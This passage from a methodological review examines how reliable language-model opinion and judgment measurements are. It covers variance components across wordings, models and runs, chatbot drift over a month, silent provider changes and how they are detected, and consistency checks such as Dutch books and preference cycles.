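| Runs and unexplained | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Repeating one prompt on one model can't reveal that another wording or model would have ranked the requests somewhat differently. The peculiarities of one combination of wording and model recur in every run, so they count as signal in Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha between the five runs was 0.91 to 0.94 for all twelve combinations, which would satisfy a researcher who had tested only one. But the error in a single call is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, so G is only 1.089/1.475 = 0.74.

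| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per item | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Extra runs do little to raise G here. Even unlimited runs of one configuration would only bring it to 0.80. Unlimited wordings on a single model would bring it to 0.88, but four calls spread over two wordings and two models already reach that value. With 60 calls per item, running one prompt 60 times gives 0.80, while running 20 wordings on each of three models gives 0.95.

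### Are the models a sample?

Kishore counts disagreement between models as error because the models are rating somebody else's text. If a researcher wants to know one model's opinions, that model's ranking of the items is part of the result, so the item × model component counts as signal. The reliability of the same single call, calculated from Kishore's components, therefore depends on whether the claim is about the text or about the model's opinions.

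| Claim | Signal variance | Coefficient for one call |
|---|---|---|
| This model would rank the items the same way if it received the same prompt again | 1.367 | 0.93 |
| This model would rank them the same way under another acceptable wording | 1.243 | 0.84 |
| Another model would rank them the same way under another acceptable wording | 1.089 | 0.74 |

For the middle claim, which is usually the relevant one for a model's opinions, four wordings run once each give 0.96, while one wording run five times gives 0.90.

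A study of several models involves the same choice. If its conclusions concern only those models, the researcher can treat them as fixed, which in Kishore's example raises G for four wordings and three models from 0.93 to 0.98. If the conclusions are about language models in general, the researcher has to treat the models as a sample. That assumption is questionable because nobody draws commercial models at random. Any error that all the models share is also counted as signal. Kishore's simulation included a shared preference for longer requests, and it raised the variance between items.

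Three models are also very few for estimating how much models in general differ. The estimated variance in how generously models rate was 0.077, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Φ for a single call would be 0.70 at the low end of that interval and 0.19 at the high end. G doesn't depend on this component, but it does depend on the item × model component. The interval for that component was much narrower (0.126 to 0.191) because 120 items contributed to it, but it relies on the assumption that a fourth model would disagree with the others about as much as the first three do.

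Three wordings also give an imprecise estimate of variance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated 200 studies with three wordings each and a true wording variance of 0.175. The estimates averaged 0.177, but their standard deviation was 0.183, and Φ ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 90% of the studies. Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked paraphrases, which are easy to add. New models are harder to find, so a researcher with only three should report the interval or limit the claim to those three.

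### Estimates from real model output

Real models can disagree much more than Kishore's simulated ones. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. The models rated the calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, with one prompt per measure at temperature zero. On average, 34% of the variance came from differences between calls that were consistent across models, compared with 67.5% from differences between items in Kishore's simulation. Another 33% came from general differences between models, and the remaining 32% came mostly from models responding differently to particular calls.

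The common part was 74% for sentiment but only 4% for a measure for which models had to count specific words such as names and dates, so precise instructions did not guarantee agreement. When all seven models were averaged, the coefficient for rankings was at least 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures, while the coefficient for levels reached 0.80 on only five.

Estimates of how much prompt wording affects results vary widely, mainly because researchers disagree about which prompts are interchangeable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave models exam questions from the MMLU benchmark under four wordings. Wording contributed 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy. Messing excluded a fifth wording that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, an omission that made many replies so long that they were cut off.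 Including that wording and scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 4% of the variance in their number. But some prompts told the model to adopt a creative persona or avoid generic ideas, so the 36% is not a wording effect as this report uses the term. The confidence interval of 35.8% to 37.1% is misleadingly narrow, because Haase and colleagues resampled only the runs and kept the same prompts and models. It therefore doesn't account for how the estimate might change with ten different prompts.

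In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) compared 16 models' ratings of school lessons with the pupils' learning gains. They estimated that the choice among three prompting strategies explained 2% of the variation in error, with an interval from 0% to 58%. They interpret the long upper tail as a sign that prompts can occasionally do great damage, but it may be long only because they tested so few strategies.

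*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) is the closest study to opinion research. Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models ten questions from international value surveys, such as whether abortion is justifiable. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across ten random seeds to the standard deviation across 30 system prompts, then divided the sum by the spread between models. This noise-to-signal ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs. It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but only two for GPT-4o-mini.

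Their method somewhat overstates the noise, because variances, not standard deviations, add up for independent errors. Some prompts also differed in tone, from friendly to combative, so they were more than paraphrases. A question with a ratio of 1 can still be useful, because that ratio corresponds to a coefficient between 0.50 and 0.67 for a single answer, and averaging over four prompts would raise this to at least 0.80.

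### Where to spend the budget

Messing also used the variance components to plan more efficient tests. In a safety benchmark where three models judged other models' responses, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, and wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions required 120 times as many judgments as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

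On MMLU, the best plan was to use all the available questions before adding wordings, which cut the error roughly in half at the larger budgets. Messing wanted to estimate an average over all the questions the benchmark might have contained, so differences between questions counted as error. A researcher who wants to place a model on a left–right scale has a similar aim and will probably gain more from adding items than from adding runs.

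No fixed number of runs suits every study. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, originally recommended set numbers of runs for checking which brands a model suggests, then withdrew them because the underlying figures had come from synthetic data. (Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.) The corrected version recommends a pilot study and a simple rule:

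n = 4 × (variance between runs) / (variance between items)

Enough runs means the number at which the coefficient reaches 0.80. With five runs, the coefficient was 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. The interval for the second figure was 0 to 0.52, so reaching 0.80 on those five versions could take about 18 runs or any larger number.

The two results differ so much largely because 250 different questions get much more varied answers than five versions of one question. Like kappa, these coefficients fall when answers vary little from item to item, even if the answers are as repeatable as before. In Zhu's simulations of a judge with a constant error rate of 4.7%, a related reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the texts became more varied. A researcher could therefore make a model's opinions look more reliable by adding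 statements that nearly everybody accepts or rejects.

The pilot also needs enough runs. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, 20 to 30 responses for most combinations of task and prompt if the researcher calculates the components directly from averages. With fewer responses, a mixed-effects model works better because it corrects for chance differences between small samples. Yes/no answers need extra care because the theory was made for numerical scales. When Messing reanalysed the MMLU results with a model designed for right/wrong answers, the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

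### How many wordings?

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct rule for choosing the number of prompt variants. The researcher runs a reference model on 100 variants of a benchmark and treats the results as the true values. The researcher then draws many random subsets of each size and compares the mean and variance of their accuracy with the values for all 100. The number of variants to use is the smallest subset size at which 95% of the subsets are within a chosen margin of those values. Lior and colleagues suggest a margin of one percentage point.

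In tests on three benchmarks, the number of variants required depended on both the benchmark and the model. A small Llama model needed at least as many variants as a larger one, so a small model may be good enough for planning how many to use.

The rule can underestimate how many prompt variants a study needs because it compares each subset with the average of the same 100 variants it was drawn from. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of five points across wordings. A study would need about 96 new wordings to get within one point of the true average 95% of the time. But subsets of about 50 would pass the test, since each contains half of the variants used to calculate the target.

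Lior and colleagues designed the rule for answers that can be scored as correct, but it would also work for the share of "yes" answers to an opinion item. The margin of error would have to be wider, because a narrow one requires too many wordings. If half of all acceptable wordings get a "yes" and half a "no", estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 96 wordings, and to within one point about 9,600.

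### Opinion fuzzing

A less formal proposal, opinion fuzzing, is to ask several models a question in 4 to 20 wordings and under several personas, such as a domain expert, a sceptic or a leftist, and then study the whole range of answers. With models from late 2025, 400 short calls cost less than four dollars. In a more speculative version, another language model plans the experiment, using the first 50 calls for a broad sample and most of the rest to investigate anything unusual.

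The proposal has several stated limits. If none of the models can answer correctly, they may still agree closely on a wrong answer. Models with similar training provide fewer independent answers than their number suggests. Nobody has shown that simulated personas disagree the way real experts do. The method also doesn't specify how much background research the models should do before answering.

Personas also don't fit the definition of a prompt variant, because "answer as a leftist" is a different request from "answer". It is better to report their effect separately than to average it into the model's opinion. It is also hard to decide how to treat a wording that shifts the answers. In the proposal's invented forecasting example, asking whether a target is "achievable" raises the estimates by 12 percentage points, and the final estimate is adjusted for this. Without a reference answer, however,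 a researcher can tell that the wordings give different results but not which of them is biased. A researcher should also confirm any anomalies with new calls, since some will be due to chance.

### What to report

Kishore recommends that researchers publish every prompt wording, how they established that the wordings were equivalent, the exact model versions and dates of access, the sampling settings, the number of runs, and the rate of unusable replies. The results should include all the variance components with their intervals, and both coefficients for the final design. Researchers should also state whether they treated the models as fixed or as a sample, since readers can't interpret the coefficients otherwise. Zhu adds that the wording component and the spread of the items should appear next to any reliability coefficient, so that readers can tell whether a high value reflects consistent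 answers or a varied set of questions.

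## How much do answers differ between runs, days and models?

A chatbot's political judgments change less over a month than they do when a user switches to another company's chatbot, as long as the system behind the first one stays the same. The best evidence comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), which used consumer chat interfaces, where users can't control the exact model version, hidden instructions or web searches behind an answer.

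### Five chatbots, thirty days

From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev gave two tasks to five chatbot configurations twice a day. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, High and Max.

In one task, the chatbots scored how each of 40 actions of the Obama, Biden and two Trump administrations would affect the long-term flourishing of the US population over 50 years. Scores ran from −5 to +5, and the prompt gave rough quantities for them. For example, +3 stood for 10,000 to 50,000 lives or 0.3% to 1% of national income. In the other task, the chatbots scored 15 hypothetical reforms, such as enlarging the House of Representatives. These scores ran only from 1 to 5 because the reforms were meant to be beneficial. For every item, the chatbots also stated their confidence and gave a reason in at most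 100 characters. The 600 runs produced 16,500 judgments.

Each run used a fresh temporary chat. The random order of the items changed daily, but both runs on a given day used the same order, and the second immediately followed the first. The difference between a day's two runs is therefore the noise floor for an identical prompt.

Vasilyev measured every difference as the absolute difference between two scores for the same item, averaged over items and days. To compare two configurations, Vasilyev paired each of one configuration's two runs on a given day with each of the other's two runs that day. To measure drift over 25 days, for example, Vasilyev paired each day's runs with the same configuration's runs 25 days later.

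| Scores compared | Average difference for the 40 actions |
|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral: 0.55) |
| Opus 5 High and Opus 5 Max, same day | 0.38 |
| Same configuration, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 (Mistral: about 1.0) |
| Any other two configurations, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

The effort setting of Opus 5 made hardly any difference beyond run-to-run variation. Switching to another model made a clear difference, though less than one point on an 11-point scale.

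Two different configurations asked on the same day gave an action opposite signs, one calling it harmful and the other beneficial, in 4.3% of answer pairs on average. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 7.3% depending on which configurations were compared. Two runs of the same Claude configuration gave opposite signs in less than 1% of answer pairs, but two runs of Gemini did so in almost 4%. Asking Gemini twice was therefore about as likely to produce opposite signs as asking two different chatbots.

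### How much does the 4% depend on the questions?

For most actions, the scores clustered tightly, and 94% of them were within one point of the action's median. Biden's expansion of parole and asylum admissions was an exception, with 54% positive scores, 29% negative and 17% zero. The probability that two of these scores drawn at random have opposite signs is 2 × 0.54 × 0.29 = 0.31. The chatbots would have looked far less consistent on a list of 40 actions with scores as divided as these.

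All five configurations gave positive average scores to the actions of Obama (+2.65 across configurations) and Biden (+2.04), and negative average scores to the actions of the first (−0.67) and second (−2.95) Trump administrations. But the prompt named the administration next to every action, and some descriptions included a judgment of the action. The description of the federal response to COVID-19 under Trump began with "Downplaying of the virus", while Biden's vaccination campaign was described as "credited with several hundred thousand US lives saved". A model could score such items consistently by following the description or reacting to the president's name, although the prompt told it to judge each action on its own merits. Vasilyev used only one English prompt for each set of items and did not test the items without the names.

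The choice of models and items probably also raised the agreement. Three of the five configurations are Anthropic's, so three of the ten pairs compare one Claude configuration with another, and the Claude configurations agreed with each other more than with Gemini or Mistral. Claude Opus 5 also helped select the actions and the reforms. An independently chosen list might contain more items on which the companies' models disagree.

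### Why did the answers change after one day?

Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral. A gradual cause such as news coverage would not normally produce about as much change in one day as in the next 24.

Vasilyev attributes the jump to an overnight change in the order of the items. It appeared in every configuration, and one more day of news can hardly change a judgment about something a president did years ago. Judgments of items that moved far in the list changed little more than judgments of items that stayed near their old place, so the models seem to have responded to the rearranged list as a whole rather than favouring early or late positions.

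This is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the order from the effect of a day passing. Two runs a few minutes apart may also be more likely to reach the same servers and settings than two runs a day apart. Running two different orders on the same day would separate these explanations.

If the order is the cause, a chatbot's answers vary more between users than the same-day figures show, because users rarely send exactly the same text.

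### Three changes behind the interface

Vasilyev also plotted the average answers for each day and looked for shifts that lasted several days. Three of these coincided with identifiable events.

| Chatbot | Dates in September 2026 | Sign other than the judgments | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 | It gave August 2026 as its knowledge cutoff instead of January | Comments 16% longer; average reform score 3.41 instead of 3.67; twice as many zero scores for actions |
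| Mistral | From 27 onwards | A renamed menu option, then a missing one | Comments on actions almost three times as long; confidence in action scores down from 4.05 to 2.92; milder scores |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 | None | Zero scores for actions up to 8% (High) and 14% (Max), from at most 2.5%; confidence down by about half a point |

Vasilyev detected the Sonnet change by asking the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff every day. Models often get this wrong, but here the answer changed together with the style and content of the judgments, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. A permutation test compared the six unusual days with all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29, and the difference in comment length had a p-value below 0.0001. Such a test can exaggerate the evidence if neighbouring days resemble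 each other for some other reason. More convincing evidence comes from 22 September, in the middle of the episode, when the reported cutoff, the ratings of how contested the reforms are, and the comment length all returned to normal for one day.

Mistral had announced that it would gradually move accounts to a new version of its app, but it has not documented which model the new Think option uses. After the move, the difference between two same-day runs fell from 0.66 to 0.46, so the 0.55 in the first table is an average of two systems. The action scores also moved 40% closer to the average of the other four configurations. Mistral would therefore have looked much more unusual in a comparison made only in early September than in one made in October.

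For Opus 5, the only evidence is the judgments themselves. Both effort settings became more neutral on the same days, which suggests a shared cause. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev continued to use Opus 5. Because Vasilyev had picked out the unusual days after looking at the data, the test compared all days before the release with all later ones. Eleven of twelve measures still differed significantly. The cause is unknown, and Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month.

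A single change can look like steady drift when a researcher plots the average difference against the number of days between answers. Only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spans Mistral's move. At a gap of 25 days, there are only five pairs, 13–17 September against 8–12 October, and all five compare the old system with the new one, so the curve rises even if neither system drifts. Two of these five pairs include unusual days for Opus 5, so part of its apparent drift may come from those days too. Plotting the daily averages, as Vasilyev did, shows the step directly.

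### Do the chatbots give the same reasons?

Two models can give an action the same score for different reasons. Vasilyev compared the models' comments using a method from search engine research. The method pools one model's 30 comments on an item, one from each day, into a search query. It then ranks all 1,200 comments on actions from a single daily run of another model by their similarity to the query and checks how near the top the 30 comments on the same item appear.

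The score is called average precision. For each correct comment, we calculate the fraction of comments up to and including that position that are correct, and then average these fractions. With two correct comments, in first and third place, the score would be (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of the actions scores about 0.025.

Vasilyev measured similarity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the words and with three embedding models. When the query and the ranked comments came from different runs of the same model, the score averaged 0.92 to 0.95. Across models, it was 0.80 to 0.84 for the actions and 0.74 to 0.80 for the reforms. The two Opus settings were almost interchangeable. The least similar pairs combined Opus Max with Mistral or Gemini and scored 0.54 to 0.66.

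These scores show that the comments are specific to each item, but are weaker evidence that the models share reasons. Almost any comment on a vaccination campaign mentions vaccines, whether it praises the lives saved or complains about the cost. Vasilyev acknowledges that such topic words account for part of the success. Having people label the reasons given for a single item would be a stricter test.

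The models also classified each reform by whether lives, income or institutions mattered most, and only 1.1% of the 4,500 answers differed from the usual choice for that reform. However, the choice was often obvious, such as institutions for a reform of the House.

### Repeated runs in a vaccine survey

A study of simulated survey respondents shows that consistency between runs still differs greatly among models from 2026. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification of 340 Americans and had the models predict how each person had answered two questions about vaccines in the 2022 General Social Survey. To measure consistency, they ran their basic prompt ten times for each person and question, at temperature 0.2.

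| Model | Alpha, "vaccines are safe" | Alpha, confidence in federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.600 | 0.769 |

GPT-5.4-mini repeated most of its answers from one run to the next, even though its alpha was only 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, falls when a model gives nearly everybody the same answer. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that 68% of respondents would strongly agree that vaccines are safe and that all the others would agree. If single runs were divided in the same way, two unrelated answers would differ 2 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 44% of the time. An alpha of 0.60 then means that two runs differed for about 0.40 × 44% = 17% of respondents. The model was still less consistent than its alpha of 0.77 on the other question might suggest for a typical survey.

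Unlike most opinion studies, this one had respondents' actual answers for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was highly consistent, with an alpha of 0.97, but it predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% had.

Huang and Lee reran some prompts one to two months later. Agreement with the real respondents, measured by a weighted kappa, changed by no more than 0.043 for any model. On vaccine safety, however, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution of answers moved closer to the real one, while Claude's moved further away. On the federal oversight question, a more formal prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's kappa by 0.057 in the first run and by 0.125 in the second. The companies may have updated the models between runs, since the same model name can point to a new version. Huang and Lee could not tell updates apart from run-to-run variation, which their confidence intervals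 do not include. The size of a wording effect measured in one month may therefore be different in the next.

### Following political answers for longer

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tracked 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The study combined 573 questions with 22 prompt versions, including ones that began "I am a Democrat". Some questions were about things the campaign should not affect, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024, and others asked about current events or the likely result. Eight of the models had no internet access, so campaign news could not explain changes in their answers.

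To track essays over time, Cen and colleagues computed an embedding of each answer and measured its distance from the average embedding for the same model and prompt. The distances changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October change appeared only for GPT-4o and matched an announced update. The other two changes have no known cause. The content mostly changed only slightly. For example, before 3 September Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by saying it was "not possible", and afterwards it began its answers with an apology.

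The step on 3 September affected models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are unlikely to have updated them on the same day. The study's Perplexity model also changed to another version on that date, so something in the researchers' own query software may have changed too. A later step, in GPT-4o with web search, coincided with more answers cut off at the study's length limit. Researchers running a longitudinal study therefore need to record their own changes as well as the companies'.

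Between the steps, answers fluctuated irregularly even at temperature zero, and Cen and colleagues could not explain why. A likely cause is the effect of batch size on the arithmetic, which also produced 80 different texts about Feynman.

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models' answers moved to the political left or right, which embedding distances don't show. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered the same 200 questions about real regulatory changes every week for 36 weeks. Their answers were generally neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged. The two trends may be connected, because a model that leaned left and became more cautious would move towards the centre. A shift between versions is weak evidence about whether any one version is stable.

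Answers can differ greatly between versions of a model, as studies of older models found. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) cites a finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) that two versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the Pew questions collected by Santurkar and colleagues. Neumann and colleagues also asked three versions to rate, from a man's point of view, how harmful various claims would be to particular groups. For claims about Black Americans, the ratings changed by about two points on average between June and November 2023.

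Some changes last only a few days. AI Watchman, the monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), tracks how often models refuse requests on 421 topics. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion in September 2025, while Texas was debating a law on abortion medication, and returned to its earlier rate a week later. The paper does not claim that the debate caused this, and with hundreds of topics, a few will show a temporary rise by chance. But if the rise was real, a researcher who measured refusals only in August and October would have missed it.

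### Detecting silent changes

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents the Stability Monitor, which checks a model for changes without asking for its opinions. The monitor sends a fixed set of prompts every few hours, 800 short requests in all. It converts the answers into embeddings and uses a permutation test to compare them with an earlier set. Testing this often makes false alarms more likely. Thirty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one in 79% of cases. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence over successive tests, using a method designed for repeated checking, and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

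In trials, the monitoring method detected a new model, different serving software or less precise arithmetic at the first check after the change. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one version of the open-weight model Kimi K2 in November 2025, the developer's service was completely stable, but almost every check of another company's service detected a change. Two researchers who report results for "Kimi K2" may therefore have tested systems that behave differently.

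More sensitive methods need fewer requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of token probabilities that can detect a single step of additional training, but only 23% of the services accessible through the OpenRouter platform returned these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use prompts for which several tokens are almost tied, so even a small change in the model can alter the answer. Opinion items on which a model is nearly undecided could also be used this way. They would be good for detecting a change but poor for measuring how far the model's opinions had moved, so a researcher would still have to repeat the full set of items after each detected change.

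## What can contradictions and agreement reveal when nobody knows the answer?

If a model accepts that Jane is taller than Tom and also that Jane is not taller than Tom, at least one of its answers is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing their heights. Agreement is weaker evidence. The chatbots in Vasilyev's test rarely gave the same presidential action opposite signs, but they could all have been wrong in the same direction.

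### Proving a mistake without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned such contradictions into a general method. The researcher looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

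The method works even on systems that no human can match. Rotating or mirroring the board should not change how the chess program Leela Chess Zero rates a position with no pawns or castling rights. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

Fluri and colleagues also applied four checks to forecasts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The table shows how often each model strongly violated them.

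| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | Every wording gets the same chance | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | The 100-metre world record can't get slower over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

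Bayes' rule looks worst partly because its threshold was easier to exceed. In the negation check, a violation was strong if the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides first, so a difference of just over 0.04 was enough. Run-to-run variation explained less than 20% of the strong violations of the paraphrase check.

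The last column shows that fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't necessarily fix the others. When GPT-4 had to write down the opposite question and answer both questions together, most of its negation failures disappeared, but it did no better on the other checks.

In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail at first but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. We can tell that something went wrong in these cases without knowing the right decision.

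### Do contradictions point to inaccurate answers?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) puts different kinds of contradiction on a common scale by treating probabilities as prices. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. Someone could sell the model a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, which guarantees a profit of at least 20 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and it is impossible if the probabilities are consistent. The guaranteed profit therefore measures how inconsistent the probabilities are, though the paper uses a more complicated pricing rule.

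One study applied ten checks to forecasters based on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared their inconsistency with their Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities once the outcomes are known. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Some checks are therefore much better guides to accuracy than others. However, the study had few forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

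A more consistent forecaster is not necessarily more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This improved results on the checks they had adjusted for, but did not reliably improve results on other checks or accuracy as measured by the Brier score. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but its answers give no information about the outcomes.

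An example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) shows why such repairs can fail. A model gives one event a 40% chance and gives a 50% chance to a second event that can't happen without the first. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the 50% was right and the 40% too low, the change makes the correct forecast wrong. Deciding which number to change requires looking at the evidence and reasoning behind each.

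Later studies found similar links between contradictions and errors in newer models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. The guaranteed profit a bettor could make from such contradictions ranged from 0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores, which measure forecast error, differed by only about a tenth. The models' rankings on the two measures still had a correlation of 0.91.

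A model's coherence also depends on how the questions are asked. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Its contradictions almost vanished when it received all 14 questions at once, presumably because it could make its numbers fit together. A researcher who wants to find contradictions should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations.

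These correlations compare models with each other, but a user usually wants to know whether to trust a particular answer. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) examined this question with seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on problems whose answers can be calculated. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful. It also assigns the source's claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its overall probability for the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A researcher can compare this figure with the model's direct answer without knowing whether the claim is true.

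Within every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the calculated figure went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly inevitable, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the gap was large, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the calculated figure had the larger average error for Claude Haiku 5.5.

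Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate lasting contradictions from unstable answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but Gemini's gaps largely persisted across wordings. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging over wordings would reduce them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of less than two percentage points, so checking for contradictions of this kind flags few of the best models' answers.

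### Circular preferences

A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking of the three. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often models produced such cycles when comparing long answers to the same question. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Cycles can have trivial causes. A model that always picks the first option will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A". A model that chooses at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, on average. In a test of 20 models using Quora questions, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. But models that strongly favoured the option in one position had more cycles, and a second test showed no clear trend once the study left these models out.

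Pooling many runs can also create a cycle that isn't present in any single run. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explores this possibility. Suppose a model ranks three policies A–B–C in a third of its runs, B–C–A in another third, and C–A–B in the rest. A then beats B in two-thirds of the runs, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds. The majority preference is circular even though the ranking in each run is not. The same can happen when people vote on three candidates.

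### Which checks work for opinions?

A contradiction between factual claims proves that at least one of them is false, but a contradiction between opinions proves only that the answers can't all belong to one coherent view. For example, accepting both "Euthanasia is morally acceptable" and "Euthanasia is not morally acceptable" is incoherent whether or not ethics has right answers.

| Check | Factual claims | Opinions |
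|---|---|---|
| Accepting a claim and its exact negation | One answer is false | Also a contradiction, though someone who thinks "it depends" can reasonably reject both |
| Different answers to paraphrases | At least one answer is wrong | Works if the wordings really mean the same |
| Probabilities that don't add up | At least one is wrong | Works for the probability that a statement is true, not for ratings of support |
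| Cases with a natural order, such as better and worse criminal records | Works if facts or definitions fix the order | Works only for people who accept the principle behind the order |
| Circular comparisons | One answer is false if the question is which of two things is taller or heavier | No single ranking fits, but the model may be indifferent or use several standards |
| Comparison with the eventual outcome | Works | Impossible |

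Ratings are often misread as contradictory. If a model rates the case for euthanasia 7 out of 10 and the case against it 5 out of 10, the ratings don't need to add up to 10, because both sides can have good arguments. The bail example also depends on the principle that a worse record should never help a suspect. Almost everyone accepts that principle, but a check based on a more controversial one would measure whether the model agrees with the researcher.

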